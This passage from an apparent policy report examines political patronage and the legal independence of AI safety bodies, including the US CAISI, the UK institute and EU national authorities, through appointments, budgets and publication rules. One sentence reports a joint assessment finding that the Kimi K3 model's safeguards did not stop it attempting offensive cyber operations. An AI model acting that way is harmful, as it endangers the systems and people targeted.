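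Nick Gallo and Lewis came closer to measuring how rewarding supporters affects performance in *The Consequences of Presidential Patronage for Federal Agency Performance* (2012). They separated appointees who had come from the president's campaign or party from other appointees, and found that programmes run by the campaign and party people performed worse. Presidents do not assign appointees at random, so part of the gap in both studies may reflect which programmes they chose to put under political control. But the graders worked for the president who had made the appointments, so any bias in their grades was more likely to favour his appointees.

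### When political ties improve the work

Guillermo Toral argues in *How Patronage Delivers* (2024) that political connections can also help officials do their jobs. If a clinic's roof leaks, a manager appointed by the mayor can call him and get it repaired, while a manager without the connection may wait months. The mayor will also probably hear quickly if his appointee neglects patients, and can threaten to replace her. He has less power over a manager without that connection. Toral tested the argument in Brazilian municipalities with two natural experiments, surveys of bureaucrats and politicians, and interviews. He found that such ties can make officials more accountable and effective, and under some conditions improve public services.

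Toral does not deny that patronage can bring in worse people or serve corrupt ends. His argument also suggests another possible explanation for part of the fall in test scores at Brazilian schools. When a mayor loses an election, the school heads he appointed lose their connections to the town hall.

Officials may also work better simply because they agree with the government. *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations* (2023), by Jörg Spenkuch, Edoardo Teso and Guo Xu, matched US federal personnel records from 1997 to 2019 with voter registrations. Political appointees changed with the president, but career civil servants stayed, so at any time many were working under a president from the other party. The researchers then compared the same government contracting officer under different presidents, much as Xu had compared the same governor under different ministers.

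Contracts ran further over budget when the officer and the president were politically opposed. The difference was 8% of the average overrun. If contracts typically cost 10% more than planned, an opposed officer's would cost 10.8% more than planned. Spenkuch, Teso and Xu think the most likely cause is morale, since people put less effort into a mission they do not believe in.

Political closeness to a superior made the colonial governors perform worse and the contract officers perform better, possibly because a governor's friend in London could give him a better colony and overlook his failings, while a career officer who happens to share the president's party gets no such protection. If so, officials work better when they agree with the government's aims and worse when they are personally protected. That would favour open political appointments over clientelist ones, but two studies of such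 different organisations are not enough to establish this.

### What carries over to an AI testing body

Some of these results should apply to an AI safety institute. Parties in Western Europe were most eager to place their own people at the very top of an agency, where a small institute is most vulnerable. Lewis's finding about experience probably matters even more in technical work. If three of a dozen testers leave with the old director, the institute loses a quarter of its testing staff, and perhaps the only person who knows how one of its tests works. Morale could also suffer if a new government gives the institute a mission that its researchers did not join to pursue.

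Toral's argument is also quite plausible for AI safety institutes. Most have no regulatory powers, so they depend on ministers for money, computing power and access to classified information, and on companies for access to models. A director whom the prime minister trusts may get all of these more easily than a distinguished outsider. This advantage would last only as long as the prime minister wanted to hear the institute's findings.

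The Brazilian evidence on jobs for supporters carries over least, because an institute has few posts to offer and few campaigners could fill them.

These studies largely leave out company influence. Ennser-Jedenastik warns that agencies with more protection from politicians may be more exposed to the firms they regulate. Gilardi and Maggetti likewise argue that an agency with little independence from politicians should be highly independent from industry, because it cannot serve both. Both arguments concern regulators, but an AI safety institute that relies on companies for its models and on ministers for its budget could come under pressure from both.

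The measures of performance are harder to transfer. Revenue, test scores and cost overruns are available every year for many units, while an institute may publish only a few evaluations, whose accuracy nobody can check until something goes wrong. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.08 standard deviations at the usual level of significance, a researcher would need about 2,450 results from loyalists and as many from independent testers, which would take 245 years to collect at 20 evaluations a year.

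Average quality is the wrong measure if the main danger is a suppressed warning. A loyal and able director could publish 19 sound evaluations and withhold the twentieth, and the institute's average would still look excellent. Evidence about a body this small has to come from the details of individual decisions, such as why a report came out late or who asked to change its conclusions.

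## How seats at AI bodies are filled, funded and taken away

A government that wants a less troublesome AI body can choose a friendly head, dismiss an unfriendly one, cut the body's budget or stop it from publishing. The law makes each of these easier at some bodies than at others. Several AI bodies have few rules of their own because governments set them up inside existing departments, whose general rules apply.

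### Who appoints, pays and dismisses

| Body | Who appoints its head or members | Term | Who can remove them | Who sets the budget | Duty to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US centre | Commerce Department | None | Commerce Department | Congress and the department | None |
| UK AI Security Institute | Its parent department, under civil service rules | None | The department, under employment law | The department and the Treasury | None |
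| EU AI Office | European Commission | None | The Commission, under EU staff rules | EU budget | No general duty to publish evaluations |
| EU scientific panel | European Commission | Two years, renewable | European Commission | European Commission | Members' interests |
| Spain's AESIA | Its governing council, on its president's proposal | None | The same council, on the same proposal | Spanish state budget | Annual activity report |
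| Italy's AgID | Prime minister or a delegated minister, after a public selection | Three years | The government | Italian state budget | None specific to AI |
| Italy's ACN | Prime minister, after a cabinet decision | Up to four years, extendable by up to four | Prime minister, after a cabinet decision | Italian state budget | Annual report to parliament |
| UN scientific panel on AI | General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | Three years | No single government | UN Secretariat | Annual summary report |

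The Commerce Department created the US AI Safety Institute in 2023 inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), without a statute to define the institute's job or protect its director. A Commerce Secretary can therefore change its mission by announcement, without asking Congress to amend a law. Howard Lutnick did so in June 2025, when he announced plans to turn the institute into CAISI, which would be "industry's primary point of contact within the U.S. Government" for testing (NIST, 2025).

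The centre has no permanent head. Chris Fall resigned as director after three months (Stanciuc, 2026), and the head of NIST is now also acting director. The directorship has no fixed term, unlike the permanent posts that Serbian governments left to acting managers, so filling the vacancy would do little to protect the centre legally.

ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) cites two former officials who said the centre's connection to the White House was recent and informal. Critics feared that the centre might alter or mute its findings in deference to the tech industry. Others thought that closeness to the president could bring it more prominence and money, which resembles Toral's argument that political ties help managers get things done. Both could happen at once. An informal reporting line is hard to examine because no document states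 who may see a draft report or ask for changes.

The centre has also stopped publishing its research, and in August 2026 Congress began asking why. If the main danger is a suppressed warning, the lack of a duty to publish may matter more than the lack of a fixed term, since a director with a ten-year term can still withhold a report. It is reasonable to keep some details secret, such as how a model helped someone design a pathogen, because publishing them could be dangerous, but that doesn't justify concealing that a test took place.

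The UK institute's budget is about eight times the US centre's $10 million a year, according to ABC News. In 2024 Araujo and colleagues listed £100 million for the UK institute for the whole period to 2030, so its funding has grown considerably. Ministers raised the budget quickly and can also cut it, and the institute has no income of its own to make up the difference.

British ministers have less freedom over staff than over money. The institute's employees are civil servants, whom departments must by law select on merit through fair and open competition. An independent commission decides when a department may make an exception. Employees can challenge an unfair dismissal at an employment tribunal. These rules protect individual staff, but they do not stop a minister from changing the institute's remit or keeping its reports private.

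The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission, and its director is an EU official. The Commission can retire senior managers "in the interests of the service", so the director has less job security than a junior colleague. The Office is not an EU agency, so it falls outside the usual research on EU bodies. *The European administrative space over time* (Ruffing, Weinrich and colleagues, 2024), for example, coded 206 regulations and amendments to measure the formal independence of all 39 EU agencies. The Commission answers to no single national government, so a ruling party in one member state would find it hard to fill the Office with its own people, though the Commission itself could still put pressure on the Office.

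The AI Act sets stricter conditions for the scientific panel that advises the Office. Members must be independent of AI companies, may not take instructions, and must declare their interests publicly. The Commission chooses up to 60 members and decides whether to renew their two-year terms, so those who want to stay have a reason not to displease the Commission. This dependence is weak, because the work is part-time and most experts have careers elsewhere.

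The UN panel is the hardest for any one government to control because its 40 members serve in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. But it assesses existing research and does not test models, so a government or company has less to gain from controlling it.

### What Article 70 requires

Article 70 of the AI Act requires each EU member state to name at least one market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act, and at least one notifying authority, which approves the organisations that certify AI systems. These authorities must use their powers "independently, impartially and without bias", and their members must avoid any action incompatible with their duties. Recital 154, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the Act, repeats these requirements almost word for word and adds only that members should keep information confidential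 (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 154*).

Article 70 requires the authorities to have enough money and equipment, and enough permanent staff who understand AI, cybersecurity, fundamental rights and several other fields. Governments must review these needs every year and report to the Commission on funding and staffing every two years. A government that underfunded its authority would therefore have to describe the authority's resources to the Commission, though in a report it wrote itself.

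Article 70 of the EU AI Act does not specify who should appoint the head of an authority, for how long, or on what grounds a government may dismiss her. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus, which simplified or postponed some of its rules. The consolidated text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 70* marks only a paragraph about guidance for companies as amended, so the Act still leaves these matters open.

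EU data protection law is much more specific. It requires "complete independence", forbids authorities to take instructions, gives their members terms of at least four years, and allows dismissal only for serious misconduct or when a member no longer meets the conditions for the job. The EU's Court of Justice has enforced that independence. In 2012 it ruled against Austria, partly because the data protection authority's office belonged to the Federal Chancellery and the chancellor had a right to information about its work. Two years later it ruled against Hungary, which had ended its data protection supervisor's term early when it replaced the office with a new authority.

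The Court might read some of the same protection into Article 70. But governments could answer that the EU's legislators chose not to put stricter rules there, since they did write them elsewhere in the same Act. Article 74 requires high-risk systems used by police, border guards and courts, among others, to be supervised by a data protection authority or a body that meets the same conditions of independence. A party would therefore face a stronger legal obstacle if it wanted its regulator to overlook a face-recognition system its own police had bought than if it wanted leniency for a donor's recruitment software.

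### Supervision by government agencies

Clyde & Co's *Preparing for enforcement* (2025) found that some countries were creating new authorities while others were giving the work to existing ones, such as data protection authorities. MLex, a regulatory news service, described a patchwork that also included telecoms regulators and media watchdogs. Article 70 permits all of these arrangements, so the formal independence of an AI supervisor depends largely on which body a government chooses.

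Il Sole 24 Ore's *Hi-tech rules* explains that Italy chose two government agencies, with AgID, the digital agency, as the notifying authority and ACN, the national cybersecurity agency, as the general market surveillance authority. Italy could instead have chosen from its existing regulators, which have unusually strong legal protection. On a scale of this protection from 0 to 1, Gilardi and Maggetti put the median Italian regulator above 0.6, compared with less than 0.3 in Germany and Austria.

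Hogan Lovells' *AI Legislation* reports that the Commission stressed the need for independent national AI authorities in an opinion of 5 November 2024, while the Italian bill was still in parliament. This was one of many objections. The Commission also complained that the bill defined AI models differently from the Act and restricted systems that were not high-risk. Italy kept the two agencies in the law it passed in September 2025.

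Italy's choice can be defended on practical grounds, because ACN already employs people who can examine complex software, and a new regulator would have to compete for them with companies and other agencies. Governments also expect a prime minister to take direct responsibility for cybersecurity. But the same prime minister may want an AI system approved quickly and can replace the person in charge of supervising it. AgID's director has a little more protection, because the government must hold a public selection, but the three-year term is shorter than a full parliamentary term.

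Spain created AESIA as a new state agency. Its president is the secretary of state for digitalisation and AI, who also promotes the use of AI in the Spanish economy. The president proposes the director-general, and a governing council on which ministries have seats makes the appointment. A minister could therefore replace the director-general without changing the law or finding fault with her work. Supporters of party government would reply that voters can at least tell who is responsible, because the secretary of state cannot blame an independent board if AESIA fails.

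Poland planned a different structure. A bill published by its digital ministry in October 2024 proposed a new commission with its own chair and seats for representatives of existing public authorities. No single minister could easily control such a commission if rival parties or independent professionals ran those authorities. If one party already controlled them, their seats would automatically go to people loyal to that party.

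### Presidential control in the United States

American law used to allow commissions more independence than most of the bodies above have. Congress could create a commission whose members the president could dismiss only for a good reason, usually "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The Supreme Court accepted this in 1935 in *Humphrey's Executor*, a case about the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law.

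On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Court overruled that decision by six votes to three. Trump had dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, an FTC commissioner, without giving the kind of reason the law required. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the majority reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one president. Anyone else who uses that power must answer to him, so he must be able to remove them. The majority held that the FTC uses executive power when it issues binding rules, decides cases and sues companies.

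Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* reads the decision as covering every multi-member agency that exercises executive power. The Congressional Research Service is more cautious about the details but thinks the president can probably now dismiss members of dozens of commissions at will. On the same day, however, the Court upheld Federal Reserve governors' protection from removal, citing the bank's "distinct historical tradition", which an AI regulator founded in the 2020s could hardly claim.

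*Slaughter* made no immediate difference to the US centre, whose director never had protection from dismissal, but it affects what Congress could create instead. If Congress gave an AI commission the power to license or fine companies, it probably could not also protect the commissioners from dismissal. A body that only tested models and published the results might be treated differently. The majority wrote that an agency exercises executive power when it "'executes' a congressional mandate against private parties", and voluntary testing does not obviously do that. But the Court declined to say where executive power ends, and it overruled the case that had been the main basis for exempting expert bodies without substantial executive power.

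The Court also left open how far the president's power extends below agency heads. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the majority's exceptionally broad language could give Trump direct control over nearly all federal employees. The Congressional Research Service says only that the decision may affect civil service protections, which is the safer reading until the Court hears a case about them.

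The Trump administration had already weakened those protections by other means. In January 2025 Trump revived a plan from his first term to reclassify career officials whose jobs influence policy. The Office of Personnel Management estimated that the change would affect about 50,000 posts, or 2% of the federal workforce, and completed the rule in early 2026. Officials in the new category, Schedule Policy/Career, lose the usual right to appeal against dismissal. The rule forbids patronage and does not require officials to support the president personally, but they can lose their jobs for obstructing his policies.

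It is unclear how many AI testers hold posts of this kind. Someone who drafts testing guidelines for the industry could more easily fall into the new category than someone who does technical work, such as measuring whether a model can write malware. At a small centre one person may do both, and reclassifying a few posts could affect most of the senior staff.

The administration's Merit Hiring Plan of May 2025 also introduced four short essay questions for applicants to most civil service jobs. One asked how they would help advance the president's executive orders and policy priorities, and invited them to name one or two that were significant to them. The personnel agency told departments not to use the answers as an ideological test. Unions challenged the question in court that November, calling it a loyalty test.

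A good candidate for a testing job could answer by naming an order on AI and promising to carry out reliable evaluations, so the essay may not exclude many able people. It could still discourage those who think the job should have nothing to do with the president's priorities. The essay is weak evidence of clientelism because applicants write about their future work in office, not about votes, donations or campaigning. This corresponds roughly to the "will you" in Stokes's question, "did you (will you) support me?", but not to the "did you". The reclassification affects officials' dependence more directly, because they could lose more by refusing an improper request.

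These rules make it legally easy to politicise the US centre. They are not evidence that anyone has exchanged a post there for support, and a president who wants control has little need for such a deal because he can give an order.

### Scoring four bodies

Researchers often turn legal rules like these into a score. The best-known index comes from *Policy credibility and delegation to independent regulatory agencies* (Gilardi, 2002), which adapted earlier measures of central bank independence. The index has five parts: the status of the agency's head, the status of its board, its relationship with government and parliament, its control over money and organisation, and its regulatory powers. Each part's score is the average of its items, and the total is the average of the five parts, on a scale from 0 (no independence) to 1 (full independence).

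Gilardi (2005), in *The Formal Independence of Regulators*, lists six items for the agency head:

- *Term of office.* More than eight years scores 1.00, six to eight years 0.80, five years 0.60, four years 0.40, and a shorter term 0.20. No fixed term scores 0.
- *Appointment.* The agency's board scores 1.00, a mix of parliament and government 0.75, parliament alone 0.50, the government collectively 0.25, and one or two ministers 0.
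- *Dismissal.* A head whom nobody can dismiss scores 1.00. Dismissal only for reasons unrelated to policy scores 0.67, no specific rule 0.33, and dismissal at the appointer's discretion 0.
- *Other government posts.* A ban scores 1.00, a requirement for the government's permission 0.50, and no specific rule 0.
- *Renewal.* A term that cannot be renewed scores 1.00, one renewal 0.50, and more than one 0.
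- *Independence as a formal requirement for the appointment.* Yes scores 1.00 and no scores 0.

The scores below use each body's own rules and leave out general civil service law. A job without a fixed term gets 0 for renewal, because the holder can stay only as long as the appointer wishes. For REM, the head is the president of the Council, and the scores use the 2014 media law, which applied when REM awarded the national television licences in 2022. That law gave Council members five-year terms, renewable once, listed the grounds for dismissal, and barred holders of public or party office from the Council.

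| Item | US centre | UK institute | AESIA | REM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Term of office | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| Appointment | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Dismissal | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.67 |
| Other government posts | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Renewal | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Independence required | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| **Average** | **0.06** | **0.06** | **0.17** | **0.80** |
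| Contribution to the full index (average × 0.20) | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.16 |

REM's average is (0.60 + 1.00 + 0.67 + 1.00 + 0.50 + 1.00) / 6, or about 0.80. Some of the coding is debatable. REM gets full marks for appointment because its Council elects its own president, but parliament elects the Council. Scoring this as a parliamentary appointment would lower REM's average to 0.71. One could also argue that barring politicians is different from requiring independence, and scoring that item 0 as well would lower the average to about 0.55. A single item can change an average by at most 0.17, so neither changing one of REM's scores nor giving an AI body one more favourable answer would close the gap.

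### Why the Serbian regulator scores highest

On paper, then, the head of a regulator that critics accused of serving the SNS has far more independence than the heads of the three AI bodies. The index is working as intended, since Gilardi set out to measure formal rules and warned against judging it by other ideas of independence. He wrote that combining the parts was "unavoidably arbitrary", and he gave them equal weight because that was the simplest solution.

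The scores show several ways in which rules can mislead. AESIA gets full marks for appointment because its governing council chooses the director, although a secretary of state proposes the candidate and chairs the council. REM gets full marks for much the same reason. The appointment item gives credit for a board's choice regardless of who chose the board. The index scores the board separately, but a high score for the head can still offset a low score for the board.

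The index also rates the US centre and the UK institute equally. Both get 0.33 for dismissal because neither has a specific rule, while AESIA gets 0 because it explicitly lets its council remove the director. The score leaves out the British civil service law that makes it harder to hire a minister's friend. Including that law would rank the UK institute higher, but the institute would still have no right to publish.

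On a full score, AI safety institutes would lose marks for lacking power over companies, which is different from lacking freedom from ministers. A body with only advisory functions gets 0 for regulatory powers, which make up a fifth of the total, so a testing institute could lose those marks even if it were entirely free to publish what it found.

The AI bodies' low scores are less surprising when compared with those of other safety bodies. Gilardi studied 106 regulators in 17 European countries and found that those for electricity and telecoms were on average about twice as independent on paper as those for medicines, food safety and the environment. In about a fifth of his cases, a ministry regulated the sector directly and scored 0. The difference between sectors fits the argument that governments make regulators independent to reassure investors, which matters less when the aim is to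 protect consumers. AI testing is more like food safety than electricity in this respect, so governments may have felt little need to protect the testers' independence.

He also found that, up to a point, formal independence was greater where governments were more likely to lose power to parties with different aims. It was lower where parties alternated in power very quickly, perhaps because a party that expects to return soon does not want to limit what it can do once it is back. A strong statute may therefore be better evidence that a government feared its successors than that it respected experts.

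Formal rules probably need support from other institutions. Gilardi and Maggetti report that regulators tended to be more independent of politicians in practice if they were older, or if they had strong legal protection in a political system where several parties or institutions could block a decision. AI bodies are all young. REM dates from 2003, but under the SNS few institutions in Serbia could block the governing majority's decisions, so REM's legal protection had little support.

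The struggle over seats at the Serbian regulator REM, despite its high score, also fits the reversed ally principle, but REM and three AI bodies are far too few cases to test it.

An index for AI bodies would also need to measure how much they depend on companies for access to models, which none of Gilardi's items does. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, argues that oversight depends on the ability to evaluate a system independently. He places the UK institute among the cases with the largest gap between the abilities of the AI and those of its overseers. A tester with a protected salary and a ten-year term would still depend on a company that decided which version of a model she could examine and for how long.

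The comparison matters in practice for the Western Balkans, where governments will have to name AI authorities as they prepare to join the EU. Since other countries have given AI supervision to media watchdogs, Serbia could give it to REM. It could also copy REM's appointment rules into a new AI law. Serbia would then have stronger formal guarantees than Spain, even if a governing majority filled the seats in the same way.

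## What has happened at AI safety bodies since 2023

Few AI safety bodies have legal protection against a government that wants to change them, and since 2023 the American and British governments have changed theirs repeatedly. The US body has had three names and at least four heads, one of whom served for four days.

### From safety to innovation, 2023 to 2025

The Commerce Department under President Joe Biden created the AI Safety Institute in November 2023. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, came from the White House, where she had advised Biden on economic policy. That made her a government partisan by Ennser-Jedenastik's standard, so political appointments at the institute began before Donald Trump returned to office.

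In January 2025 Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI safety but left the institute in place. Kelly announced in early February that she was leaving. Two weeks later, news reports said the administration was about to dismiss as many as 500 of the roughly 3,400 staff at NIST, the institute's parent body. Meyer (2025), in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency*, explained that the institute might not survive because the administration was targeting people still on probation, usually in their first year, and most of the institute's staff were that new. NIST eventually dismissed far fewer people, and the institute carried on.

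A rule that picks people by length of service does not depend on their loyalty or opinions, and it would have heavily affected any new office. The same plan threatened the NIST team that funded chip factories. The plan is therefore weak evidence of hostility to AI safety in particular.

The change of name is better evidence. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the institute into CAISI in June 2025, he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" (quoted in Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). The institute's work changed less than the language used to describe it. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), observers expected CAISI to turn from safety to acceleration, but it kept testing models and published an evaluation of the Chinese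 company DeepSeek. This is politicisation at most, because an elected government had announced a new policy and its agency had partly adopted it.

### Two directors in three months

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former OpenAI researcher who had most recently worked at Anthropic, to direct CAISI. He lost the post within days, and accounts differ on how. Mitchell, writing for the conservative Daily Signal, reported that Burns was still going through the entry formalities when the department selected Chris Fall instead. A department official thanked Burns and said the department had decided to move in a different direction. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, cites a Washington Post report that Burns had to leave because the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic.

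Anthropic was then in open conflict with the administration. It had refused to let the Pentagon use its models without restrictions, and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth had declared the company a "supply chain risk to national security".

One can defend the removal as a guard against company influence. Burns would have had to judge the products of Anthropic, which he had just left, including Mythos Preview, a model with hacking abilities so dangerous that the company had given it to only about 40 organisations. But the same worry should have applied to his time at OpenAI, which none of these accounts describes as a problem. Milder remedies also exist, such as selling shares or staying out of decisions about a former employer.

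The administration had been more flexible with David Sacks, the venture investor who served as Trump's AI adviser. Sacks defended himself by saying that he had sold stakes worth hundreds of millions of dollars and that the government's ethics office had approved his waivers, which let officials work on matters that affect their own investments (NPR, 2025). The accounts of Burns's removal do not mention a similar formal review of his interests.

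The other explanation is a loyalty test. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, wrote in a letter to Lutnick that many people believed hostility to Anthropic was the reason (Khanna 2026). Khanna is a political opponent and offered no new evidence, but his explanation fits the Post's account better than a general rule on company ties. If this explanation is right, the test was unusual because it excluded a man associated with an adversary, whereas a Balkan ruling party typically looks for someone who owes their career to the party.

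Fall does not look like a party client either. During Trump's first term, he directed the Energy Department's Office of Science, which spends billions of dollars a year on research. Like the economics professor who took over Portugal's energy regulator, he was qualified and acceptable to the government.

Fall resigned on 20 July, after three months. Axios' *Trump AI security agency head resigns* reports that a Commerce official said the appointment had always been temporary. But in April the department had called Fall "the next Director" and praised his scientific leadership without mentioning any time limit. Khanna's letter treats Fall as another director the White House pushed out, but Axios and MeriTalk report only a resignation.

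Arvind Raman, who had become head of NIST three weeks earlier, took over as acting director. The department expected to name a permanent successor within weeks. More than three months later, on 8 November, the Associated Press reported in an article carried by ABC News that there was still none. The delay may simply reflect difficulty in recruiting. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told Congress in July that the government struggled to recruit testers who could easily earn more in companies, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The treatment of Burns is unlikely to have made recruitment easier.

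### The order to stop publishing

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced new testing agreements with AI companies. According to the release (NIST, 2026), developers often supplied models with their safeguards reduced or removed, and the agreements allowed testing in classified settings. Later that month the Commerce Department took down a section of its website about agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI without explaining why, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

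A larger change followed in June. Trump signed an executive order on 2 June that asked companies to give the government access to advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order made the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA responsible for a classified process to measure the models' hacking abilities. A week later the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while they carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the Journal's report and names National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of the officials.

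The stated worry was that people could misuse models such as Mythos for cyber-attacks or biological weapons. This is a serious reason for secrecy, and companies may also share less with the centre if they expect the information to become public.

Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, accepted much of this argument. In a letter to Cairncross and Kratsios, Budd (2026) praised the NSA's expertise and warned of foreign theft of American technology. But he also argued that open findings help later researchers, and asked the two officials to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". His criticism is useful evidence because he belongs to the president's party, so partisanship can't explain it.

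The centre has published some research since the June order, so the Associated Press's statement in November that it "has stopped publishing its research" is too broad. NIST's publication list includes assessments, both released after the order, of GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, two models from the Chinese company Z.ai. The centre also published draft guidance on measuring how much AI helps people carry out dangerous tasks, with comments open until February 2027. In July, the centre and the UK institute released a joint assessment of Kimi K3, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations.

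So the centre continued to warn the public about dangerous Chinese models while its reports on unreleased American ones stayed private. One could see this as protecting American companies. Budd valued CAISI's work partly because it publicly compared Chinese models with American ones. But there is also a reasonable security argument for the difference. Anyone can download the Chinese models, so a warning helps users and gives attackers little they could not find out themselves. Tests of the unreleased American models may involve confidential material and versions that the public will never get.

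Under Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025, CAISI was to test Chinese models for Communist Party talking points and censorship and, where appropriate, publish the results. Khanna complained that the centre had stopped publishing them. Politics explains this gap less well, since an administration that merely wanted to flatter American firms would have had good reason to keep publishing. Khanna gave Lutnick until 1 September to justify the restrictions on publication and the departures of both directors.

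A third explanation is a struggle between offices. Some officials told the Journal that the June order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) described a clash between Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and The Information later blamed staff turnover and turf battles for disrupting Trump's AI plans. An official who wants to take over another office's work has reason to silence that office, regardless of what its tests have found.

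The order does not seem to have been a favour to the leading companies, because OpenAI had called for CAISI to be strengthened the week before. The order may still have suited a company with a bad result to hide, but nobody outside the government and the companies can check whether it did.

### Closer to the White House

The October and November reports concern who supervises the centre, by then called CAISSI. On 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official gave poor coordination with the Commerce Department as the reason. On 8 November, the Associated Press published its account of the informal reporting line to the White House.

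The two reports may describe the same arrangement. Both say the White House wanted a more direct line to the centre, and the earlier one relies partly on serving officials who had no obvious motive to embarrass the administration. This makes the move itself fairly credible, but its purpose is harder to establish.

The case for giving CAISI more weight and money starts from how little influence it had. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* recounts that in June the Commerce Department told Anthropic to block foreign users from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then its strongest models. CAISI is part of that department and had apparently tested the model days before. Yet Transformer found that the tests had little effect on the decision, which resulted from a contest among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. Testers might have more influence if they worked for people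 who take part in such decisions.

Kratsios also said publicly that CAISI could benefit from more resources. Its regular budget stayed at $10 million in fiscal years 2024, 2025 and 2026, from Biden's last budgets through Trump's first. A loan from a government technology fund brought the 2026 total to about $15 million. According to Transformer, the UK institute has almost six times as much funding and more than three times as many staff. This is roughly consistent with the Associated Press's figure of eight times the funding, which leaves out the loan.

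The House science committee unanimously approved a bill in June that would write CAISI into law and give it $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, thought the centre needed closer to $100 million, which would be more than its British counterpart has.

The best evidence for political control is Cairncross's position. He was one of the officials who told the centre to stop publishing, and under the October plan he would supervise some of its most senior people. He might use that position to decide more carefully what is safe to release, or to keep more of the centre's work secret. The centre would have no independent chief to object, since Raman is only acting director and also has to run the rest of NIST.

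Reuters also reported that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to manage the centre jointly with him about six months earlier, around the time Burns was hired and removed. Shared control would help to explain why one part of the government chose a director whom another part found unacceptable. The SNS could usually count on its members to agree on a candidate before a vote, whereas the American record seems to show several would-be patrons competing for one small office.

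That competition continued after Trump named four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force. The Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, was to coordinate federal policy. Stan (2026) notes in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that the group has no statutory authority. Its power depends on the president's support, as does the power of the advisers who already oversee the centre.

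If closer ties give the centre influence, its budget should rise and companies should start crediting it with finding faults in their models. In July, Transformer noted that OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents for their latest models listed several vulnerabilities found by the UK institute and none found by CAISI. If the purpose of the ties is control, reports that embarrass the government should remain secret even when they contain nothing useful to an attacker. Outsiders can check the first prediction much more easily than the second.

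### The charge against the effective altruists

Supporters of the Trump administration can answer that their opponents filled the centre with allies first. In March 2024 VentureBeat reported that NIST staff had threatened to resign over the expected appointment of Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, to the AI Safety Institute. They objected to his ties to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the best ways to help others, and to longtermism, which prioritises the distant future. Critics say the movement's concern with human extinction distracts from present harms such as bias and misinformation.

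VentureBeat's sources said that Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo had ordered the appointment herself and that the department had rushed it through without telling staff. If they were right, a politician bypassed the ordinary process to appoint someone whose beliefs were known. But the report relies on at least two anonymous sources, and it names no employee who threatened to leave.

Christiano was also plainly qualified. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists told VentureBeat that Biden's order required work on chemical, biological and nuclear dangers, for which Christiano was "extremely qualified". Kaushik sympathised with NIST's scientists, who were used to measuring things that already existed, but thought fast hiring deserved praise. Raimondo announced Christiano as head of AI safety, along with four other senior staff, on 16 April 2024, according to Akin Gump's *Commerce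 Department Announces New Leadership of US AI Safety Institute* (2024).

The wider accusation is about money. The month after the institute's founding, House science committee members from both parties criticised NIST for not announcing a competition for research grants connected to it. One possible recipient was RAND, a think tank linked to effective altruist donors. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) alleges that Jason Matheny, an adviser to Biden, used a little-known law to hire people connected to a nonprofit that a major Anthropic investor had funded, and that these staff then pushed for policies Anthropic supported. Matheny left the White House in June 2022, more than a year before the AI Safety Institute existed, so the episode does not show how the institute chose its staff.

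Sacks has made the broadest version of the charge, that public distrust of AI is manufactured. Fortune (2025) reports that he cited the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt in support. She has documented hundreds of groups that favour strict regulation or a halt to advanced AI, and traces much of their funding to a few donors, including the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.

A common funder can create real dependence. If most jobs in a field rely on the same few donors, a researcher who expects to leave government may hesitate to contradict them. The accusation is also a reason to read some of the criticism of the Trump administration carefully. Transformer says its main funder is Coefficient Giving, the philanthropic organisation that Moskovitz backs, so it has an interest in how people see this dispute. That does not make its account of CAISI wrong, and the Journal and Budd's letter support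 part of it.

The charge fits Christiano less well. As a leading researcher from OpenAI, he could find work with many employers who owe nothing to those donors. Until he joined the institute, he was also a trustee of the trust that helps choose Anthropic's board, a closer tie to the company than many people noticed. Yet he was still head of AI safety in July 2026, a year and a half into Trump's term.

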